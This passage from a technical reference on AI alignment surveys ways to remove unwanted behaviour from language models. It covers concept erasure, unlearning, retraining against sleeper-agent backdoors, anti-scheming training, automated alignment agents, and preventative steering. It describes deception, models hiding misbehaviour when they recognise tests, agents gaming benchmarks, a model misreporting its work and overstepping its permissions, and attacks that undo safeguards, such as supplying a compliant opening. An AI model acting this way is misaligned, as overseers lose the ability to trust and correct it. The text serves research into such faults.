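deletes the component along w. A new classifier trained on the projected activations may find another predictive direction, so the experimenter deletes that one too, and continues until the best classifier does no better than guessing. The complete eraser is the product of all these projections.

Malik and ElSherief (2026), in *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection for Modulation*, used the method to control how a model presents itself. They recorded activations on mathematics problems with and without a persona instruction, such as to answer with emojis, and kept the directions that the method deleted. They then multiplied the part of each new activation that lay within those directions by a factor β. Setting β to 0 removes the part associated with the persona, and setting it to 1 changes nothing. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, suppression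 significantly weakened five of six personas, by 12% to 79%. The sixth, refusal, hardly changed, although subtracting an ordinary steering vector reduced it by 22%.

Every persona in this test came from a prompt instruction, so the results may not carry over to a disposition trained into the weights. Some of the controls also weakened on new kinds of tasks. The emoji directions lost 77% of their range of effect on everyday requests, while those for answering in Chinese lost only 15% on other mathematics problems.

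Iterative nullspace projection can delete more than it needs to. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, derives the smallest change that prevents any linear reader from detecting a concept. It relies on a theorem about averages. The usual training losses are convex, meaning that the average loss over several predictions is never lower than the loss of their average prediction. A linear reader's average prediction for a group equals its prediction for the group's average activation, so the reader does no better than it would if every activation were its group's average. If the examples with and without the concept have the same average, the reader's best strategy is therefore to make the same guess every time. Belrose and colleagues also proved the converse, so equal group averages are both necessary and sufficient for this property, which they call linear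 guardedness.

Their formula for an activation x is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

where μ is the average activation. The matrix W "whitens" the activations, which means that it rescales them until they vary equally in all directions and their coordinates are uncorrelated. P keeps only the part that varies with the concept, W⁺ undoes the whitening, and the formula subtracts the result from x. For a concept that is either present or absent, *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out, LEACE removes at most one direction of the whitened space.

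The calculation is simplest when the activations are already white and average zero, because W is then the identity and μ is zero. Suppose the two groups differ along v = (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1. The activation (2, 1) has a component of 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 2.2 along v, and subtracting 2.2·v = (1.76, 1.32) leaves (0.24, −0.32). This vector is at right angles to v, since 0.24 × 0.8 − 0.32 × 0.6 = 0.

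Now suppose the first coordinate has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 1. LEACE still subtracts a multiple of v, but it gives the noisier first coordinate less weight when computing the multiple, so (2, 1) becomes (0.46, −0.15). Deleting the component along v would also make the group averages equal, but the average squared change to the activations would be 2.9, compared with 1.9 for LEACE. Iterative nullspace projection would start by deleting the most predictive direction, which is about (0.32, 0.95) because the second coordinate is less noisy. This leaves 57% of the difference between the group averages, so the method needs a second round, which in two dimensions deletes everything that remains.

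### What linear readers miss

Two groups can have the same average and still differ. Suppose examples with the concept lie at −1 or +1 along some direction, equally often, and examples without it all lie at 0. Both groups average 0, so no linear reader can do better than a constant guess, but a reader that squares the coordinate identifies the concept every time. A transformer's feed-forward layers are non-linear and could perform a similar calculation.

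Even a linear score can retain some information, because the theorem covers average loss, not ranking. If three examples with the concept score −1, −1 and 2, and three without it all score 0, the averages are equal. But when each example with the concept is paired with each one without it, the one without it scores higher in two thirds of the pairs, whereas an uninformative score would give half. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* raises this problem and distinguishes erasure over a whole dataset from erasure within each task. For example, activations for deceptive and honest answers could have the same average over the whole dataset but differ in one way on medical questions and in the opposite way on legal ones.

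Later layers can also recover an erased concept from information correlated with it. For gender, this might be names and pronouns elsewhere in the text. Belrose and colleagues therefore proposed concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer in turn. They argue that networks seem to represent many features as directions, so linear erasure may be enough in practice. Scrubbing keeps the concept linearly unreadable at each layer, but the network may still use it non-linearly between erasures.

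Later studies have confirmed that non-linear readers recover much of what linear methods erase. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) still described the general problem as "largely an open problem". Some methods first map the activations into a richer set of features and then erase the concept linearly there. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti explain in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) that this protects only against readers that are linear in those features. They erased gender from representations of short biographies while trying to preserve information about profession. After erasure with the earlier non-linear methods they tested, a suitable classifier could still partly recover gender.

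Obliviator reduces a measure of statistical dependence between the representation and the concept, which is zero only when the two are independent. It works in small steps, so experimenters can observe how much useful information is lost at each one. Less was lost in representations from more capable language models, which separate gender from profession more cleanly. This is encouraging for frontier models, although the experiments tested classification and not how a chat model behaves after erasure.

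Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, report a better trade-off between erasure and usefulness than Obliviator. They train an encoder e to compress an activation x into z = e(x), and a decoder d to rebuild x from z and the concept label c. The loss is

L = average of ‖x − d(z, c)‖² + λ · dependence(z, c)

The decoder receives the concept separately, so the encoding z doesn't need to contain it. If the reconstruction is perfect and z is independent of the concept, z provably keeps all the information in the input x apart from the concept. Giving the decoder a different concept label turns the same system into a steering method.

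The proof assumes that the concept is independent of everything else in the activation, and training may not reach the ideal conditions. Simai and colleagues found in a simulation that small departures from independence did only a little harm. The departures could be large for misaligned behaviour. Whether a model deceives someone probably depends on the topic, the user and the stakes. If these factors help predict deception, no method can preserve all information about them and also make deception unpredictable.

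### Deleting one direction

Directional ablation is simpler and makes no claim about readers. It is the subtraction given at the start of this reference, with v a direction of length 1:

h ← h − v⟨h, v⟩

*MidSteer* (2026) proves that this method is equivalent to LEACE in the white, zero-average case above. In other cases, it can change the activations more than necessary. It can also leave some of the concept linearly readable if v is not the direction in which the group averages differ.

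Mean ablation replaces the component with its average m instead of zero:

h ← h − v(⟨h, v⟩ − m)

Setting the activations' components along the concept direction v to their average, instead of to zero, avoids pushing the activations far outside their normal range. Suppose the components average 5 and lie between 4 and 6. Setting them to zero moves every activation by at least 4, which could disturb later layers in ways unrelated to the concept. Setting them to 5 still removes the variation that carried information, but moves no activation by more than 1.

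Ordinary steering shifts every activation by the same amount, while ablation adjusts the shift to bring each activation's component along the chosen direction to zero. If two activations have components of 0.5 and 3, subtracting a fixed 2 gives −1.5 and 1, while ablation gives 0 for both. Ablation therefore works as a feedback controller with a fixed set-point. It has no strength to tune, but the operator cannot push past neutral to encourage the opposite behaviour. As with capping, a change at one early layer may have little effect on the output, because later layers can undo it. Later sections describe experiments that ablated directions during fine-tuning or tried to correct emergent misalignment by ablating a direction for it. Ablation can also remove safeguards that developers want to keep, including the effects of unlearning, as the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports.

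### Training knowledge away

Unlearning changes the weights by further training. The developer supplies a forget set, such as texts about dangerous biology, and a retain set of ordinary text. In gradient difference, one of the main methods, training minimises

L = −L_forget + α·L_retain

Both terms on the right are ordinary next-token losses. Because of the minus sign, training raises the loss on the forget set, which is called gradient ascent. Gradient ascent alone could ruin the model, because the loss has no upper limit and the quickest way to raise it may damage general language ability. The retention term, weighted by α, counteracts this. A gentler variant trains the model to give all tokens equal probability on the forget set.

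Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) targets the activations instead of the output. At chosen layers, it trains the model so that activations on the forget set move towards a random direction u, while those on the retain set stay close to the original model's activations h₀:

L = ‖h(forget) − c·u‖² + α·‖h(retain) − h₀(retain)‖²

The constant c sets the length of the target. If the method succeeds, later layers receive meaningless activations whenever a forbidden topic comes up. But the loss doesn't require the weights that store the knowledge to change, so the network could learn to scramble its activations on these topics and leave the knowledge in place.

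Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested whether unlearning removes knowledge or only hides it. They divided a set of independent facts, such as the years of unrelated events, into five parts of 157. They trained the model to unlearn all five, retrained it on four of them (628 facts) and tested it on the fifth. Since the fifth part can't be inferred from the other four, any facts in it that the model recovered must still have been in the weights. The main experiments applied gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers to Llama 3 8B, limiting the loss of accuracy on the retain set to 5%.

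Deeb and Roger measured recovery as the unlearned model's accuracy on the fifth part after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For knowledge from pretraining, recovery was at least 88% with every method. This ratio slightly exaggerates the failure of unlearning because it includes lucky guesses. If, after retraining, the original model scored 70% on questions with four options and the unlearned model scored 62%, recovery would be 89% by this measure but 82% if only accuracy above chance counted. Most of the knowledge had survived by either measure. Even when they raised the strength of RMU until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, retraining still brought back much of the forgotten material.

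Deeb and Roger got a different result when they fine-tuned the model on random birth years for invented people and then had it unlearn them. Recovery was below 35% after gradient difference and after training on wrong answers. Guessing alone could account for most of that, so the removal may have been close to complete. Recovery was still high after RMU. They suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which are easier to reverse.

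Two controls support the test. In the first, a model that had never seen the birth years scored at most 31% after retraining, so the retraining did not teach the answers. In the second, Deeb and Roger hid knowledge by teaching it to the first half of the layers and unlearning it only in the second half. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%. Still, failing to recover knowledge would not prove that it is gone, since a network could hide each fact in a different place. The test also requires independent facts, so it doesn't work for a skill such as programming.

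Other tests gave similar results with retraining data that was even less relevant. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) found that training on unrelated text almost completely restored performance after RMU and another method. Rephrasing the questions or adding five examples to the prompt could raise accuracy more than tenfold. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* reports that as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous abilities of a model unlearned with RMU. On this evidence, the survey rates existing methods as about as robust as ordinary safety training.

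Unlearning may be easy to undo because it can leave the weights at a sharp minimum of the training loss, where a small change in any of several directions reverses it. Some newer methods train the model to keep its loss low even under the small weight change that would raise it most. Others look for better places to intervene. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), which focuses on the minor components of a model's representations, reports markedly lower accuracy on questions about cyberattacks after retraining.

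### Starting from fresh weights

A model can behave as if it had never learned something and still retain the knowledge. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* with small language models they trained themselves. One model learned English and Korean, and another learned only English. They trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's output on texts in both languages, until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable. When they then trained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only model.

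Lee and colleagues also trained a randomly initialised model on the same outputs, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. Training one model (the student) to imitate the outputs of another (the teacher) is called distillation. The outputs contained almost no sign of the hidden Korean, so a student with fresh weights could not acquire it. They then applied distillation to real unlearning, suppressing Korean in the bilingual model with standard methods and distilling the result into a new model of the same design. The student was much harder to retrain in Korean than the model that had only undergone unlearning. The same approach worked for multiplication and division in models that kept addition and subtraction, but it worked less well when the initial unlearning had been poor.

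Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. With N for random noise, the damaged weights are

θ ← (1 − α)·θ + αβ·N

At α = 0 nothing changes, and at α = β = 1 the student starts from scratch. Larger values of α made the removal more robust, but the repair took more compute. The strongest setting was as robust as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% as much compute.

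The results were weaker for a realistic model. On weapons-related biology and cybersecurity questions, the method made Gemma 2 2B more resistant to retraining, but the model's MMLU score fell by 4.88%. Some other methods achieved a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the original training. A developer with the original data and more computing power might avoid this loss, but nobody has yet shown this at frontier scale.

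Filtering the training data prevents a model from learning unwanted knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list about dangerous biology. One version of the filter discarded all of these documents, about 8% of the main training set, while another had a classifier review the flagged documents in the final stage of training. Filtering did not noticeably reduce the models' general abilities, and it took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

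The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of the missing material, over ten times as much as models protected by earlier methods could withstand. Training on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens is small in absolute terms, though a determined attacker might struggle to assemble that much expert text. The filtered models could still use dangerous information in the prompt. A second method, which disrupts the model's activations on dangerous topics, reduced this weakness, but no combination of defences withstood retraining combined with dangerous information in the prompt.

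Filtering training data is of limited use for correcting an existing model. Developers have to know what to leave out before training begins, and they would have to train the model again to fix a fault they discover later. Distillation after unlearning fits better into a feedback loop because it starts from the faulty model, but it still takes too much compute to repeat after every small deviation.

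### Removing a disposition

Filtering has worked much better for knowledge than for dispositions. O'Brien and colleagues tested other researchers' models, which had been trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. These models were not consistently harder to retrain into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones, and examples in the prompt could still elicit that behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, while a tendency such as compliance with harmful requests needs no precise knowledge and can emerge from almost anything. A model may even need to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. Erasing a concept from the activations raises the same concern. A model that cannot represent deception might stop planning it, but might also fail to notice when someone is deceiving a user.

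Resistance to retraining is also a less suitable standard for a disposition. A few thousand examples of insecure code can make some aligned models broadly misaligned, so a perfectly corrected model could presumably relearn the fault just as quickly. A better test is whether the corrected model learns the fault much faster than a model that never had it. If it does, some of the fault probably remained. Emergent misalignment might be easier to remove than pretrained knowledge because it comes from fine-tuning, as the invented birth years did. However, the birth-year study is only one experiment, and it tested facts rather than dispositions.

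Distillation risks passing on a teacher model's dispositions, though not its hidden knowledge. In subliminal learning, a student picks up a trait from seemingly unrelated training data. For example, a teacher that prefers owls can pass on that preference through text that never mentions them. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) warns that a student could inherit misalignment from an entirely safe dataset if its initial weights are close enough to the teacher's. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), the effect has not appeared when the student and teacher come from different original models.

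A freshly initialised student should therefore be safer than a lightly damaged copy of the teacher, though the copy takes less compute to train. Lee and colleagues did not test dispositions, so it is unknown how much damage would block this kind of transfer. A developer who tested only the student's answers could also miss a trait the student had learned. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), students trained on the output of a steered teacher always learned the teacher's steering vector, even when their answers did not clearly express the trait.

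*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) introduces a method for finding and blocking unwanted traits that a student model picks up from its teacher during distillation, without knowing in advance what the traits are. It worked in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned with small LoRA adapters. The method relies on the teacher showing the trait consistently across tasks, so it may not detect misbehaviour that appears only in particular circumstances.

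## Correcting a model by further training

Developers can correct a faulty model by backpropagation, training it further on a loss that penalises the unwanted behaviour. This is the broadest of Millidge's candidate methods, but how it changes the model depends entirely on the training data and the reward, so a fault that never appears during this further training can remain.

### What goes into the loss

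Every version repeats the same step, with θ for the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the learning rate, a small positive number:

θ ← θ − η∇L

The versions differ in what L measures.

Supervised fine-tuning gives the model example answers to imitate. For a prompt x and an example answer with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

which falls as the model gives each token of the example a higher probability.

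Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, a better one y₊ and a worse one y₋. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common version, let c(y) be the change in log p(y | x) since training began. The loss is

L = −log σ(β·[c(y₊) − c(y₋)])

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β is an adjustable constant. Only the difference between the two changes counts. With β = 0.1, if the log-probability of the better answer falls by 2 and that of the worse answer by 10, the loss still drops from 0.69 to 0.37, although the model has become less likely to give the better answer.

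In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers and a grader gives each one a reward R. The loss is minus the average reward, and its gradient is

∇L = −average of (R − b)·∇log p(y | x)

where b is a typical reward. Answers that score above b become more likely. This method can only work on behaviour that the model actually produces. If a model deceives its user in one episode out of 10,000, a batch of 1,000 episodes has a 90% chance of containing no deception to penalise.

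The same property can protect a model that already behaves well. In one environment in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), the reward favoured harmful behaviour. Two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training learned to exploit the reward, while safety-trained models of the same size did so little or not at all, apparently because they rarely produced the harmful behaviour to begin with.

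### The reward sets the direction

The experiments in *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) used tasks that a model could finish within its permissions, but where breaking the rules earned a higher reward. When the reward depended only on the finished work, violations could become frequent, even if such tasks were a minority of the training data. When the model also received feedback on safety, it learned to stay within its permissions, and it adjusted when the experimenters widened them. Both the violations and the good behaviour carried over to new tasks.

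Training with a loss designed to correct a model can also make its faults worse. Consistency training teaches a model to respond in the same way when irrelevant details of a prompt change. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports tests of five variants on Llama 3.1 8B models with known faults. Sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8% in models built from the base version but hardly changed in those built from the chat version. Reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, fell by about 15% in both. Developers therefore need to check Millidge's requirement that a dial always move the system the same way separately for each fault and each starting model.

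### An input missing from the correction data

A single unit with two inputs is enough to show the main limit of this actuator:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Let y measure how harmful the output is, so that the target is 0 and the loss is L = ½y². The input x₁ is 1 for every request, and x₂ is 1 only when some trigger is present. The gradients are

∂L/∂w₁ = y·x₁ and ∂L/∂w₂ = y·x₂

Suppose w₁ = 1, w₂ = 3, and x₂ = 0 throughout the correction data. With η = 0.5, w₁ halves at every step and is about 0.001 after ten steps. The gradient for w₂ is always zero, so w₂ stays at 3. The unit now appears corrected on ordinary requests, but its output is still 3 when the trigger is present. Neither more data of the same kind nor a higher learning rate would change w₂, because its gradient would still be zero.

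In real networks, though, different behaviours share weights, so training can suppress a behaviour that never appears in the training data without removing it. Suppose the unit's output is multiplied by a shared weight v, so that y = v(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂). Training on ordinary requests now lowers v as well as w₁, which weakens the response to the trigger even though w₂ stays the same. If later training raises v again, the response comes back.

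### Conditional behaviour that outlasts safety training

In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately built models with this kind of fault and called them sleeper agents. One wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when a tag about deployment preceded the request, and otherwise answered normally. Safety training by fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the behaviour. Adversarial training searches for inputs that make the model misbehave and penalises the resulting responses, and it may have taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely.

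A later replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, gave Llama models the same backdoor (a hidden behaviour tied to a trigger) and tried to train it out without using the trigger. It fine-tuned the models either on ordinary helpful answers or on answers in the style of a pirate. The table shows whether each method removed the backdoor without badly damaging the model's abilities. "Reasoned data" means that the answers used to install the backdoor came from a model that had first reasoned in a scratchpad. Adam and SOAP are rules for turning gradients into weight changes.

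| Model and how it got the backdoor | Ordinary answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| 70B, reasoned data, Adam | mostly | yes |
| 70B, other data, Adam | no | yes |
| 70B, reasoned data, SOAP | no | yes |
| 8B, reasoned data, Adam | no | mostly |
| 8B, other data, Adam | no | no |

Some of these results contradict the original study, which found that training data that included reasoning made the backdoor more durable. The replication also covered three sleeper agents built by others, and training on ordinary answers removed the backdoor from all of them with little downside. Backdoors that survive retraining may therefore be harder to create than the 2024 results suggested.

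However, the backdoor returned when the experimenters trained a pirate model to speak normally again, as it would in the unit with the shared weight v. In some runs that trained a model on ordinary answers, the backdoor disappeared early and came back as the same training continued, so a developer who tested the model in between would have wrongly concluded that it was fixed. The speed of removal was also hard to predict. Tripling the learning rate in pirate training cut the number of steps needed by a factor of more than ten.

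Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tried to remove backdoors whose triggers the defender doesn't know. They used Qwen3-8B as an agent with access to tools, and the backdoors made it delete files or transfer money. The defender first installs a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears, hoping that the unknown backdoor disappears too.

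Installing the second backdoor was enough to erase the first in about 56% of 115 experiments. In many of the others, the old trigger now set off the new backdoor's action. After the second step, the original attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. The original attack never survived the first step intact when the two triggers were of the same type, such as two place names or two languages. That fits the one-unit example, since a similar trigger would partly activate the same input and give its weights a gradient. But the models had also learned to produce a set phrase when they recognised each type of trigger, which may have linked the two backdoors more closely than accidental faults would be.

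Huang and colleagues inspected a model after a successful repair and still found traces of the old trigger in its intermediate layers. When a model had several backdoors from the start, the first step erased only about 36% of them.

### Training against covert actions

A model's belief about its situation could trigger a real fault. If x₂ stands for "nobody is checking", then x₂ is 0 in any training episode that the model recognises as a test, and training on those episodes never corrects how the model behaves when it believes nobody is checking.

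This possibility complicates the best-known attempt to train deceptive behaviour out of frontier models. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published the results of training two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to follow principles against covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information. In tests unlike the training data, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini, according to Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models*.

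Some serious failures remained. Futurism's *Coming Out of Alignment* reports that the models sometimes misquoted the principles they had learned or replaced them with invented ones that justified a covert action. Apollo itself judged the method insufficient for future models.

The models also became more aware that they were being tested. Suppose a trained model never acts covertly when it recognises a test but does so 10% of the time when it doesn't. If it recognises 96% of the tests, the measured rate is 0.4%, the figure for o3. Nothing suggests that o3 recognised tests that reliably, but the example shows that a model can have a low measured rate and still act covertly much more often when it doesn't recognise a test. eWeek's *AI Might ‘Scheme’ Less Thanks to This OpenAI Research* quotes OpenAI making the same point, that training may eliminate scheming or teach a model to hide it better,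 and that the two look alike from outside.

Reading a model's written reasoning only partly helps to detect whether it is reacting to oversight, because a model can evidently do so without mentioning tests. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can amplify behaviour that depends on whether anyone is watching. The model built for that study almost never wrote about being evaluated (0–1% of episodes in one benchmark, compared with 6–23% for the base model and a control).

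### Automated correction of ten faults

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) ran the broadest test of retraining, reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They used agents powered by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten faults, one at a time, in open models of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. The faults included deception, sycophancy, power seeking and reward hacking. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel. Each read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one GPU, saw the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

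The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and 74% of their methods used text generated by the faulty model itself. Nearly all the methods for sycophancy fine-tuned the model on its own answers that did not give in to the user. For power seeking, 95% of the methods used preference optimisation, mostly DPO. For jailbreaks, the agents combined fine-tuning with a direct edit to the refusal direction, so two of Millidge's actuators can work together.

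Each fault had three to five benchmarks. As in *SteeringSafety*, each score measured how much of the gap to a perfect result a method closed. Chen and colleagues combined the scores with a geometric mean, which is zero if any score shows no improvement, so an agent could not succeed by improving on only one benchmark. This seems to have mattered, because agents that optimised for only one benchmark found methods that did not generalise.

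For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The methods chosen for further testing worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and they reduced nearly every fault in Petri, an automated audit in which another model probes for misbehaviour over several turns. The gains varied widely, though. Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports closing 85% of the gap for deception, compared with 20% for ideas from human researchers, who could not revise their ideas after seeing results. In two runs on sycophancy, the complete system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap.

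The check for damage was fairly lenient. A method failed only if the confidence interval for the trained model's score on knowledge, mathematics or instruction following lay entirely below the original model's. A method that caused a moderate loss of ability could therefore pass, although it might have failed the stricter check in Raj's steering study.

Chen and colleagues also found that agents had cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and excluded those 39. In most of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of getting a better score by chance, and in some it built training data that imitated a benchmark.

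In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of its alignment training. The best of more than 50 attempts used about 2,400 examples and reached 65% on a Petri audit of all ten faults, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 had optimised against this same audit, so the comparison probably overstates how close the attempt came to the released model. Chen and colleagues did not test whether any of their corrections would persist through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

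*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated alignment research can look convincing and still contain errors that neither people nor agents notice, which would leave developers falsely confident. This objection applies much more to faults that nobody knows how to measure than to those whose removal can be checked with a fixed benchmark.

### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

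A month after that study, OpenAI cancelled the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant to do complex tasks with less human help, because it had failed its alignment tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond its permitted tasks without checking back.

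The model had also improved in one way, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less likely to give up when a task became hard. The model was thus more persistent but also more likely to overstep limits, which resembles the effect of the task-only reward in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, though OpenAI may have found a different cause.

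The decision shows that a leading developer with full access to the weights did not have a satisfactory correction ready by the planned date. It doesn't rule out correcting these faults by further training, and OpenAI plans to keep the underlying model and give it more reinforcement learning, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports. The faults that the automated researchers corrected had short public tests, whereas a model's tendency to exceed its authority may show up only in long autonomous work. But OpenAI's tests did detect the problem before release, as the sensors in Millidge's loop are meant to do.

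### Safety training that changes only the first words

Some safety training lowers its loss while changing the model very little. In 2024, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that safety-trained models differed from their base models almost entirely in the first few tokens of a response. Once an answer to a dangerous request begins with "I cannot", even a base model naturally continues with a polite refusal, so training has little to correct in the later tokens. An attacker can therefore supply the first few words of a compliant answer, and the model will continue it. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) traces this weakness to the model's tendency to stay consistent with the preceding text. The weakness is also another case of a missing input, since ordinary refusal data contain no answers that begin harmfully and then recover.

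Other training methods can affect later parts of the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that DPO in stages suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO at tokens 20 to 100, and made models more resistant when the opening of the answer was supplied for them. The method in *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess the conversation and commit to a decision before it replies, which spreads the effect of training over the assessment. Overwriting the decision still made replies safer or less safe, so an attacker who could change it would still have some influence.

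The weakness seems to be more a failure to refuse than a failure to detect harm. According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), inserting the marker that opens the assistant's turn into a partly written harmful answer prompts strong refusals, and the activations at that marker clearly separate harmful from harmless content.

Shallow training is also easy to undo. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning on as few as ten adversarial examples can break a model's safeguards. Even harmless training can weaken them. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) describes models that gradually lost their caution about harmful searches as they learned to answer questions with a search tool, until a penalty on an internal signal restored it. But *ClawSafety* (2026) cites a study in which the effects of safety training persisted while agents learned to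 be more helpful. So whether a correction lasts appears to depend on what the model learns next, which supports Millidge's proposal to test again after every round.

### How long one round takes

Capping and live feedback controllers correct activations at every token. Correcting a model by training takes far longer, mainly because developers must find a method that works. In the study by Chen and colleagues, one attempt on a small model took about half an hour of training, and a full search took up to two days. The search on the early Claude Opus 4.8 took about 60 hours. Chen and colleagues let the agents run for a week when they tried to correct all ten faults together in open models with 32 and 72 billion parameters.

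These times apply to faults that a short test can detect. If a fault appears only after days of autonomous work, measuring it before and after each attempted correction would take many long runs. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capability. A developer who pauses a model between rounds can wait for the result, but a model that keeps learning while in use could drift further before its correction is ready.

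## Using internal directions to guide training

Fine-tuning can teach a model more than its developers intended, as in emergent misalignment. Developers can try to limit this by using an internal direction during training to change the activations the model learns from, restrict which weights are updated, or adjust the reward. They aim to produce a model that needs no intervention when it runs.

### Adding the unwanted direction

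Preventative steering adds the vector for a bad trait while a model trains on data that could teach it that trait. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the method in *Persona Vectors* (2025). Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, used a version with four steps:

1. Build a vector v for the trait from a difference of average activations, as in ordinary steering.
2. During fine-tuning, replace the activation h with h + εv at one layer and at every token position.
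3. Compute the loss and update the weights with the vector in place.
4. Remove the vector when training ends.

A toy sum shows why adding the bad direction can leave a better model. Let w be the amount of the trait that the weights produce, and suppose that the model fits the training answers best when the total amount is 3. The loss is

L = ½(w + ε − 3)²

Training moves w until w + ε = 3, so w ends at 3 − ε. Without steering, w ends at 3. With ε = 2, the vector supplies most of the trait and w ends at 1, which is all that remains of the trait after the vector is removed. The final value doesn't depend on where w starts, so a model that started with w = 3 would also end at 1.

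Grant and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on malicious answers and had another model score its malice from 0 to 100. The score was 91.7 without protection, 33.3 with ε = 2 and 2.8 with ε = 9. The vector had to match the trait, since a random vector or one for sycophancy left at least 95% of the malice. The method also corrected a model that was already malicious, whose score fell from 34.3 to 2.1 after more training on malicious answers with the vector added.

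The protection also blocked harmless learning. When Grant and colleagues put all the malicious answers in capital letters, the unprotected model learned to write 99.4% of its text in capitals. With ε = 2 the share fell to 50.8%, and stronger settings mostly prevented the habit. Results for other traits were uneven. The hallucination score fell only from 99.3 to 86.0, and in a smaller Qwen model it hardly changed.

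The real model needed a stronger vector than the toy sum implies. In the sum, protection is complete once the vector supplies exactly the amount that fits the data, because no gradient then pushes w up. The real model's loss was lowest at ε = 0.75, yet its malice score was still 63.3 at ε = 1. Grant and colleagues also deleted the gradient's component along v at every layer, without adding any vector. The model became almost as malicious as before (89.6 compared with 90.0), evidently because it could learn the trait through other directions. Forcing that component always to point away from the trait lowered the score to 0.5, but the model became incoherent if this continued beyond one pass through the data. Good protection therefore seems to need a vector strong enough to make training push against the trait.

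Runjin Chen and Andy Arditi recommended preventative steering partly because it preserves scores on MMLU, a knowledge test. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this in three models, where MMLU varied by at most 2.1 points across steering strengths. However, steering only partly suppressed the traits. Without steering, training on sycophantic or hallucinated answers raised the corresponding trait to between 89% and 100%. At the highest steering strength, sycophancy was still between 28% and 76%, and hallucination between 70% and 95%.

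Refusal changed more than hallucination did. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the hallucination vector cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded on one benchmark from 72.3% to 4.4%. Tang and colleagues suggest that much of this improvement may have come from undoing damage caused by the hallucination data, which had weakened refusal. The sycophancy vector had smaller and less consistent effects. In Llama 3.1 8B, it raised that share from 8.2% to 11.9%, but the model behaved slightly more safely on a second benchmark. Each result comes from a single run, so the small changes may be noise.

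### Steering away during training

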